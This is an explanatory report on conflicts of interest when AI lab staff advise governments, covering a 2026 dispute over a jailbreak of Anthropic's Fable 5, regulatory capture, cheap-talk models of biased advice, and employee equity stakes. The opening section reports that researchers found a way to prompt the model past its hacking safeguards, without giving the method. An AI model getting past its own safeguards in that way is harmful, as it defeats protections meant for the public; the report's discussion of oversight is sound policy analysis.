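# Conflicts of interest when AI company staff supply regulatory expertise

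## Why regulators depend on company staff, and what a conflict of interest is

Governments need technical knowledge to regulate the most advanced AI systems, and much of it belongs to people with ties to the companies that governments would regulate. A small number of firms, called frontier labs, make the most capable general models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the best-informed people a government can consult draw a salary from one of these labs, own shares in one, or rely on one for research money. Their advice may be sound, but it may also lean towards the company's interest, sometimes without the adviser noticing. This is a conflict of interest, which medicine, finance and public administration have faced for much longer than AI policy has.

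The US government ran into this problem in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in hacking. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

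Officials had to decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous, and most of the people telling them had something at stake. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops AI models. Anthropic's side argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models allowed the same thing, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to talk to officials. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of a cybersecurity company, who rejected the label and described the research as defensive. Public bodies did have some knowledge of their own. The National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 came out, and Britain's AI Security Institute had also been attempting jailbreaks, as SiliconANGLE reported. But the finding that led to the order came from Amazon, and the main technical rebuttal came from Anthropic. The public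 could check neither, because the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Which knowledge only insiders have

Company staff hold some kinds of regulatory knowledge much more tightly than others.

Outsiders know least about how labs build their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and made the code open source for four. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data or the length of training. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell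 from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Labs have respectable reasons for withholding some of this, since a published method helps rivals and thieves as well as regulators, but whatever the reason, regulators can't get the information from public sources.

Test results are easier to get. Anyone with access to a model and enough skill can attack it and record what happens, as Amazon's researchers did. But the lab largely controls access before release. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 US technology and finance firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. It then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies, and later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, which officials approved. Outside testers also tend to test the finished product, while the lab's own staff have seen earlier versions fail and know which weaknesses they patched.

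After an incident, the company and the government may each hold part of the evidence. During the Fable 5 dispute, the news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Intelligence agencies might know who the group was, but the companies that ran the model would hold any records of what the group typed and what the model answered.

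Regulators also need to know how a rule would affect model releases. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. Outsiders can test part of that claim, and many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix. But only the lab has the engineering plans and revenue forecasts needed to estimate how many releases it would cancel, and a lab that opposes a rule gains from a high estimate.

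Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks that oversight of frontier AI might cover, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening models against jailbreaks, watching for illicit requests and giving models to government for testing before release. Ball thinks only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for any of these tasks. It seems right that developers must do the work, but someone else could still check it if they understood it.

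### Why the knowledge sits in companies

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced one. The other seven were joint projects or came from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list does not cover every model, but the gap is too large for the selection to explain.

Computing power is a large part of why regulators depend on company staff. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computation used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. It also cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the processors that train AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Researchers with these resources can study a frontier model from outside and sometimes find things its makers missed, but they cannot train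 a comparable one.

In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 31.59% into academia, while government has taken under 5% in every year since 2010, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The trend in industry's share is less clear. The chapter describes it as flat, yet Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* puts it at 77% in 2022. Together, the figures suggest that industry's share fell while the number of new PhDs it hired stayed flat. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and industry hired about 77 in both years. The extra graduates went to universities, and government gained almost nothing. These figures cover only new PhDs, so they are weak evidence of where experienced researchers work.

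Pay makes it hard for governments to catch up. The ordinary US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 a year in 2025, while frontier labs advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus equity (shares or options in the company) that can be worth far more. Governments do employ testers, at Britain's institute and at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025), but they recruit from the same small pool as the labs. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) points out that the same people are qualified to work for an AI regulator and for the industry, which can lead to group-think even if nobody does anything improper.

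### Conflict of interest

Under the standard definition, a person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge or advise on behalf of others, such as the public, and a private interest that might improperly influence how they carry out that duty. The private interest may be money, but it may also be a career or a friendship.

An interested party has a conflict of interest only if it also has the duty. Jassy runs Amazon for its shareholders. If he volunteered his warning, officials received a tip from a company with a stake, as governments often do. If officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5 and report back, Amazon was advising the government, and its $13 billion holding gave it a conflict of interest. It is uncertain which happened. Nolan could not establish whether the White House had requested the tests, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked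 for feedback on the model.

A company can have a conflict of interest even when its interests point in opposite directions. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to lose if the government pulled Anthropic's best products while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, but it stood to gain as a developer of competing models. No outsider can say with any confidence whether Amazon stood to gain or lose overall, but the definition requires only that the interest could improperly influence the judgement.

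The OECD's 2003 guidelines for public officials distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest. Suppose a government tester owns shares in a frontier lab. If she evaluates that lab's models, the conflict is actual. If she works on weather forecasting software, it is potential, because a transfer to the evaluation team would make it actual. Suppose instead that she left the lab years ago, sold all her shares and has no prospect of returning, but a newspaper finds her name on an old staff list. The conflict is then apparent, because a reasonable reader would suspect an influence that does not exist. Agencies still take apparent conflicts seriously, because people who distrust a tester will also distrust her results.

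A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, which may result from marriage, inheritance, an old job or a new assignment, and having one is not misconduct. The tester with lab shares has a conflict before she has judged anything. It would be misconduct to hide the shares, or to take part in a decision after the rules required her to step out. The rules are based on position because other people can't see a person's motives, and the person is often unsure of them too.

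A conflict of interest does not show whether advice is true. Another team could rerun Amazon's prompts, for example, to check whether they got attack information out of Fable 5. An engineer who warns that AI is dangerous may be right even if they own shares that rise when buyers think AI is powerful. The same applies to an investor who calls the danger overblown and owns shares that strict rules would hurt, or a campaigner whose salary comes from a donor with firm views on the matter.

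### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation steadily shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. A person can have a conflict of interest before making any decision, whereas capture appears in the decisions of a whole system over time. An agency where many staff have declared conflicts might still regulate well.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Stigler was thinking of established firms that welcome licences and price controls because these keep newcomers out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research separates this narrow sense of capture, in which a monopoly comes to control its own regulator, from a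 broad one that covers any special interest's influence on any kind of state action. Under the broad sense, weakening a rule can be capture as much as tightening one.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, builds on the broad sense of regulatory capture and defines it as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, it isn't capture when company engineers help an agency write a better rule, or when an agency writes a bad rule on its own. The public interest is the hard part to define. When Wei and colleagues asked experts to name the proper goals of AI regulation, the experts came up with 14 different ones.

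Capture can work through material reward, as when an official favors a company because they hope for a donation or a later job, or because they depend on the company to fund their post. Dal Bó's review also covers threats.

Industry can also influence regulators by controlling information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one form of this in 2010. US agencies must consider the comments that anyone submits on a proposed rule, and the law sets hardly any limit on volume. A well-funded industry can therefore submit so much technical detail that only the industry can follow the argument. Withholding information can work just as well, and it is much cheaper when companies disclose as little as the frontier AI labs do.

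James Kwak, writing in 2013 about financial regulators, described a third route, cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook without being paid to, because they identify with its people, admire their status or move in the same circles. A similar influence is visible in AI, at both companies and universities. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant at a frontier company engaged actively with the idea of AI systems that automate AI research, and reported regular talk about it at work. Academic participants had often given it little thought, and one attributed the scepticism around them to culture. An agency that hires from either group will bring in that group's assumptions.

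Conflict-of-interest rules deal best with material rewards. Making an official sell shares removes a temptation, but it doesn't give the official any figures besides the company's, or change a view of the future that the official absorbed while working at a lab and now takes for granted.

### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which of these routes the AI industry was using in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or teams from US advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, three from European think tanks and one from a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each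 interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
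| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and prominent executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

The experts interviewed mentioned influence through information far more often than influence through money. Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews, and experts disagreed about whether job moves between government and industry were yet a serious issue. Their complaint about information was that companies withheld facts, such as how OpenAI had built GPT-4. They hardly mentioned the flood of information that Wagner describes.

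The former congressional staffer described how expertise can sway a debate. The staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where challenging them is like disputing the military's own statistics with the military. The staffer also observed that congressional offices with more technical staff were less likely to attempt the most extreme forms of regulation. The interview does not show whether those offices had absorbed an industry view or had learned that some proposals would not work.

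Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. The majority feared weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to shape competition, and one of those said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The political argument has often focused on the opposite concern. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is Stigler's version of the charge. Either outcome would count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use, and they note that some companies' accusations of capture seem self-serving.

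The numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, but a channel can be conspicuous without changing any policy. The sample was small and recruited partly through referrals, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Excluding company staff kept their interests out of the results, but also their knowledge. The interviews also took place before the US, Britain or the EU enforced any rules on general-purpose AI.

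Later work points to similar channels and draws a harsher conclusion. Most of the 2024 interviewees had stopped short of calling US policy captured, but Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They found that the dominant industry narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps ‘how Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. That fits the high score for agenda-setting two years earlier. They also found widespread "elusion of law", meaning violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, which companies can do without an adviser inside government.

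## What a regulator can learn from an adviser with a stake

A regulator who knows that an adviser has a stake can still learn from the advice. In a simplified setting, economists have worked out how much, and philosophers have asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Most of this work is not about AI, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

### One adviser and no way to check

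Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of advice from an interested expert. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because a message costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, works through the simplest version. Applied to a regulator who must decide how strict a rule should be, it goes like this:

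1. The right strictness is a number m between 0 and 1. The adviser knows m. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely.
2. The adviser sends the regulator a message, which may be true or false.
3. The regulator sets the strictness, y. The regulator's loss is (y − m)², so the regulator wants y to equal m. The adviser's loss is (y − m − b)², so the adviser wants y to be higher by b.

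The adviser and the regulator both know b, which measures the conflict of interest. A positive b would fit a company that sells safety testing, or a campaigner whose donor favors strict rules. For a lab that wants lax rules, the same results hold with the scale reversed.

The regulator can't rely on exact numbers from the adviser. Suppose b is 0.05 and the adviser knows that m is 0.40. If the regulator took reports at face value, the adviser would report 0.45. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would report 0.50, the regulator would subtract 0.10, and so on without end.

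Vague messages can work because they rule out small exaggerations. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" (m is below 0.133), "medium" (between 0.133 and 0.467) or "high" (above 0.467), and the regulator sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. An adviser who knows that m is 0.40 wants a strictness of 0.45. Saying "medium" gives a strictness 0.15 away from that and saying "high" gives one 0.283 away, so the adviser does best by truthfully saying "medium".

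The cut points must lie where the adviser is indifferent between two neighboring messages. At m = 0.133 the adviser wants 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.300. In general, this condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length a, then N ranges have a total length of Na + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must equal 1 and a must be more than zero, so the adviser can have N distinguishable messages only if

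2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum.

The regulator's uncertainty about m, measured as variance, is 1/12 before any advice. It falls to 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 with N messages. The table gives the best case for several values of b.

| Conflict of interest (b) | Messages | Cut points | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
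| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A small stake does little harm, but the advice quickly loses value as the stake grows. At b = 0.2, the adviser can say only whether m is above or below 0.1, and the answer is "above" nine times in ten. At b = 0.25 or higher, the regulator learns nothing from asking.

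Even these figures are upper limits. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the adviser says nothing useful and the regulator ignores the advice. The theorem behind the ranges still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

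A regulator who understands the adviser's bias is not misled on average. For every b in the table, the average strictness is 0.5, the same as with an honest adviser. But the regulator and the adviser both lose precision, and the adviser gets no stricter rules on average in return. The adviser would therefore gain by giving up the stake, if the regulator could see that it was gone.

Instead of asking for advice, the regulator can let the adviser choose the strictness, up to a ceiling. If b is below one half, the best ceiling is 1 − b, according to Wolitzky. At b = 0.2, this cuts the regulator's expected squared error by 65%, compared with 27% from advice. At b = 0.25, where advice is worthless, it still cuts the error by half. If the adviser is a lab that wants lax rules, the law instead sets a minimum, and the lab, which knows more, decides how far above it to go. The regulator has to keep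 its promise to accept that choice, because the lab will choose differently if it expects officials to tighten the rule once its choice has revealed what it knows.

### Several advisers and several questions

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two fully informed advisers, one after the other, about a single number. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they want to push the decision the same way, but it always helps if they want to push it in opposite directions. In the second case, a round of rebuttal can reveal everything the advisers know. So when five labs all oppose a rule, a regulator may learn no more from all five than from the one that would lose least under the rule.

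For a debate to be useful, the regulator must know that the two sides have opposed interests. Amazon had interests on both sides of its Fable 5 dispute with Anthropic, so that debate may be less useful than it looks.

Advisers can reveal much more when there are several questions to answer. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two advisers can then typically reveal everything they know, however large their conflicts of interest. The regulator asks each adviser only about matters in which they have no stake. Suppose a rule must set how many days a model is tested for hacking risks and how many for biological risks. One adviser sells hacking tests, the other sells biological tests, and neither cares about the other's business. The regulator can ask each about the other's field and believe both answers.

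This fails if the two answers compete. If the law caps testing at 60 days in total, the seller of hacking tests gains by understating the need for biological ones, because that leaves more days for hacking. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi proved a general result of this sort in 2008. A more basic difficulty in AI is that people tend to have a stake in the subject they know best, so the seller of hacking tests may not know enough about biology to advise on it.

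Even a single adviser with a very large stake can sometimes give useful comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale and doesn't mind which. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lab that dislikes all testing equally could credibly say which of two risks more deserves the one test a regulator can run. If the lab found one test slightly more awkward, its answer might follow that preference instead.

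### Evidence that can be checked

Everything so far assumes that the regulator must take the adviser's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, modeled people who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For instance, a lab might have test logs that it can show or withhold but cannot forge.

Suppose each lab's logs give a danger score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and each lab wants the regulator to believe its score is low. If the regulator assumed a score of 0.5 whenever a lab stayed silent, every lab with a lower score would publish. Silence would then mean a score between 0.5 and 1, so the regulator would assume 0.75, and labs with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish as well. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain from publishing. The regulator therefore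 learns every score, however large the labs' stake is.

This result is far more encouraging than the cheap-talk one, but it requires the regulator to be sure that the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab never ran the test. Silence could then mean that the lab has no score or that it is hiding a bad one, so the process stops early. Labs publish scores up to about 0.59 and hide the worst 41% of the scores that exist. A rule that requires labs to run a particular test therefore fills a gap in knowledge and also removes an innocent explanation for silence.

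Labs have other innocent reasons for withholding evidence, such as keeping technical details from rivals and thieves. Confidential disclosure to the regulator removes much of that excuse. Evidence that only the lab can interpret is little better than the lab's word, so the regulator also needs staff who can read the logs.

### Where advice about AI differs from the models

The cheap-talk model assumes that the adviser knows the answer, but nobody knows how dangerous the next generation of AI models will be, including the people building it. When a lab's scientist gives a vague forecast, the regulator can't tell whether the scientist is holding something back or doesn't know anything more precise.

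The model's adviser also distorts deliberately, whereas many real advisers believe what they say. Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts* that interests can make even an expert's sincere opinion less accurate. Sincere bias may be easier to correct. If a stake has raised an adviser's honest estimate from m to m + b, the adviser reports m + b and doesn't raise it further because they expect the regulator to discount it. A regulator who knows b can subtract it and recover m. If the regulator doesn't know b, though, the precise, sincere estimate can be more misleading than a vague one.

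An AI adviser's bias, b, is often unknown. Officials may not know how many shares the adviser owns, and even when they do, they may not know which policy would raise the share price. They can ask the adviser, but *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) treats an expert's declaration of bias as cheap talk, which the decision-maker must decide whether to believe. A declaration is more useful if someone can check it against share records.

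In the basic model, the regulator has no information of its own, but a real regulator may have some. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that this can make the adviser's messages less informative, because an adviser who expects the regulator's evidence to correct part of an exaggeration risks less by exaggerating. In some cases the regulator ends up worse off overall. The result concerns claims that nobody can verify, so it is a weak argument against hiring technical staff, who can turn some of those claims into evidence that the regulator can check.

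Finally, the adviser in the model speaks only once, while lab staff talk to the same officials for years, which gives them a reason to protect a reputation for accuracy. But repeat work can also weaken an expert's incentive to be accurate. Goldman mentions expert witnesses whom the defense regularly hires in certain lawsuits, and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony in the current one.

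### Why twenty advisers may count as three

Asking more people helps less than it seems to if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity, all equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. For 20 advisers with r = 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3. However many more the regulator consults, the figure cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3. A 21st adviser of the same kind raises it from 2.99 to 3.00, while one adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise it by a full 1.

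The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Colleagues at one lab see the same internal tests and may own the same shares. Researchers at several charities may depend on the same donor, and academics in one department may have picked up the same scepticism from one another. If everyone in the group leans the same way by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce the lean.

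Goldman gives a more general test, starting from the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. When expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. Y can fail this test without always agreeing with X. For example, if an official agrees with 80% of a lab's correct assessments and 80% of its incorrect ones, the official's agreement is no extra evidence that an assessment is correct.

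Y can pass the test by using separate evidence, as an outside team would by attacking Fable 5 with its own prompts, or by looking seriously for a flaw in X's reasons. A small group that does either can outweigh a larger group that doesn't, so a head count, such as a survey of AI experts, is hard to interpret without knowing how the respondents reached their views.

### Statements against interest

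People tend to give more weight to a statement that harms the speaker. US courts even admit some hearsay for this reason, when the speaker can't testify and a reasonable person would have said such a damaging thing only if they believed it. In the cheap-talk model, too, the message that goes against the adviser's interest is more informative. At b = 0.05, when the adviser wants strict rules, the message "low" narrows m to a range of 0.133, while "high" leaves a range of 0.533.

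How much a regulator can learn from an adviser's statement depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the adviser would make the statement if it were true divided by the probability if it were false. Take an engineer who owns shares in a lab and would lose money if the government restricted its new model. Suppose the engineer would call the model dangerous with a probability of 30% if it were dangerous and 3% if it were safe, and would otherwise call it safe. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 10, so an official who had put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it to 71%. If the engineer calls the model safe instead, the official should lower the chance only to 15%, because the engineer would probably say that even if the model were dangerous.

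Now suppose the official isn't sure what the engineer's interest is. Warnings may make the product look powerful and push the shares up, or lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals more than the engineer's company. Say there is a 50% chance that the engineer gains from a warning, and that an engineer who gains would call the model dangerous with a probability of 90% if it were dangerous and 60% if it were safe. Averaged over the two possible interests, the probability of a warning is 60% if the model is dangerous and 31.5% if it is safe. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.9, down from 10, so the official should now put the chance of danger at 32% instead of 71%.

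Much of the argument over warnings from frontier labs is about which of these two calculations applies. Some people think the staff are putting their own income at risk, and others think they are advertising or seeking rules that keep competitors out. The same reasoning applies to other groups. Officials learn little when a venture capitalist with large AI holdings says the dangers are overblown, but they would learn more if the same person called for strict limits. A safety campaigner who says a risk has turned out to be small also speaks against their own interest, since donations may depend on the risk.

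A regulator can learn more from an adviser whose interest could bias the advice in only one direction. Jiang summarises a 2003 model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which investors don't know whether a stock analyst is honest or gains from talking the stock up. In the model, the analyst's bad news is credible but the good news isn't. A regulator who doesn't know whether an engineer still owns shares in a lab is in the same position, but only if those shares couldn't give the engineer a reason to warn of danger.

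Giving something up to speak is good evidence that an adviser is sincere, but the adviser may still be wrong, even when their interest is clear. An engineer who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one is equally likely to call either dangerous, so the ratio is 1 whatever the engineer gave up. How the speaker was found also matters. If a lab has 1,000 engineers like the one in the example, about 30 of them would call a safe model dangerous. A newspaper could find one such engineer whether or not the model was dangerous, so finding one is almost no evidence. The regulator needs to know roughly what share of the staff would say the same.

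### Choosing between experts

Officials who can't judge the technical question themselves can consider more than an adviser's interests. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts: the arguments each one gives, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

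If a layperson has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks it is reasonable to trust the other more. As an example of how interests can affect research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Given this gap, a reader learns little from the absence of criticism in a company-funded report. The gap doesn't prove that the company-funded reports were wrong, since companies may pay for research mainly on drugs they expect to do well.

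Regulators can seldom find an unbiased expert in disputes over AI. Goldman concedes that both sides often have compromising interests, and he considers bias across a whole field a bigger problem than money because outsiders find it harder to see. For example, a research community might habitually overstate its findings to win funding. That could be true of researchers who build AI, or who doubt that it will amount to much, as well as those who study its risks. An expert with no financial interest may still reason badly. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else.

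Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson in 2000 couldn't work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Some AI forecasts can be checked in the same way, such as a prediction about next year's test scores, but predictions of catastrophe can't. Someone who is good at forecasting test scores may also be no better than others at judging whether a model would escape human control. Track records are therefore less useful for the questions that most worry regulators.

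The layperson's other tools also take some skill to use. If one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman counts that as a sign that the first has greater expertise. An official watching the debate can look for this, but may need technical knowledge to tell an answer from an evasion, and a well-coached speaker may sound more fluent than a better-informed one.

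None of these tests of the person shows whether their argument is sound. If an engineer says "in my judgement this model is safe", the official has only the engineer's word, and the engineer's shares are a good reason to give it less weight. But if the engineer says that a filter blocked 98% of dangerous requests and hands over the logs, the official can have someone else count the blocked requests, and the engineer's shares have no bearing on the result.

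Even so, officials need to consider an adviser's interests when judging an argument, because an adviser can say only true things and still leave out facts that point the other way. Knowing what the adviser stands to gain helps an official guess what is missing. For example, it makes sense to ask an engineer who owns shares in a lab which tests the model failed, and to ask a campaigner whose donor fears AI which ones it passed.

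## Company shares held by AI experts

Frontier labs pay their technical staff partly in equity, so an engineer who advises a government may own shares in the company that the advice is about. The stake is often worth many times the engineer's salary, and engineers usually keep it after they leave the job. It gives them a financial reason to favor rules that would raise the share price and oppose rules that would lower it. How strongly this incentive affects their advice depends on the size of the stake and when they can sell it.

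### From grant to cash

Equity usually comes as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. Someone with 10,000 options at $2.91, the average exercise price at Anthropic, could pay $29,100 for shares that were worth $830,000 at Anthropic's listing price of $83. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, and the holder pays nothing for it. For a long time, OpenAI instead gave its staff profit participation units, which were claims on part of the company's future profits.

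Old options gain and lose value much like shares, but the value of newer ones can change more in response to news. If an $83 share rises by 2%, an option with an exercise price of $2.91 also gains about 2%. If the exercise price is $75, the profit from exercising the option rises by 21%, from $8 to $9.66.

Employees' equity grants vest, or become theirs, over several years, typically four. Often nothing vests during an initial period called the cliff. Anthropic's cliff is six months, according to a former researcher quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December, the Wall Street Journal reported. Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay as well as to care about the share price, because those who lose their jobs for criticising the company generally forfeit it.

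Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company invites investors to buy staff shares at a set price and decides who may sell and how much. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had reportedly authorised sales of more than $10 billion, so the sellers kept a good part of the shares they could have sold, and therefore a financial interest in the company.

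Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, but its staff can't yet sell most of their shares. They are bound by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some time after a listing, which keeps heavy selling from pushing the price down. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. They can sell more after each earnings report over the next year, until no shares are restricted. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that holders could sell 315 million shares on the first day and that outsiders can't tell how many they sold.

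Resale also depends on US securities rules and the company's own insider trading policy, according to *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for a listing prospectus. An employee who knows about an unannounced model may therefore have to wait to sell even after the lock-up ends.

Because of these dates, a former Anthropic engineer who joined a government testing agency in December 2026 could have sold only about a tenth of their stake by then. Even if they were willing to sell the rest, the agency would employ a large shareholder for months, whatever its rules on selling or recusal.

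### How much the staff hold

Most reports of the Anthropic listing said that the company's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion between them, an average of $44 million each. This figure is an estimate, and Fore describes it as one. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, says only that employees are "reportedly" sitting on that sum.

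The reported figure is roughly consistent with Anthropic's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites filings that list about 1.8 billion staff options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91), or $144 billion, and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion.

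The lock-up terms provide a second check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the group could sell at most 10% of its locked-up holdings on the first day. If the 315 million shares allowed were the full 10%, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and awards, worth some $256 billion after exercise prices. But this group includes former employees, consultants and non-founder directors. If some of the $232 billion also belongs to people who have left, current employees hold less than $44 million each on average. Such totals also usually include unvested awards.

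The average is also far above what a typical employee has. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee held roughly $10 million. Fore uses CNBC's count of employees with more than $100 million, which was at least 400.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial data the company gave investors. That is one year's pay, while the Anthropic figure is a stake built up over several years and increased by a rising share price. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, which implies about $6 billion of stock pay in the year. The Journal calculated that OpenAI's average per employee was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before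 they went public.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff options | About 1.8 billion, average exercise price $2.91 | Company filing |
| Other Anthropic staff awards | Over 1.1 billion | Company filing |
| Value of both at $83 | About $235 billion | Calculated from the filing |
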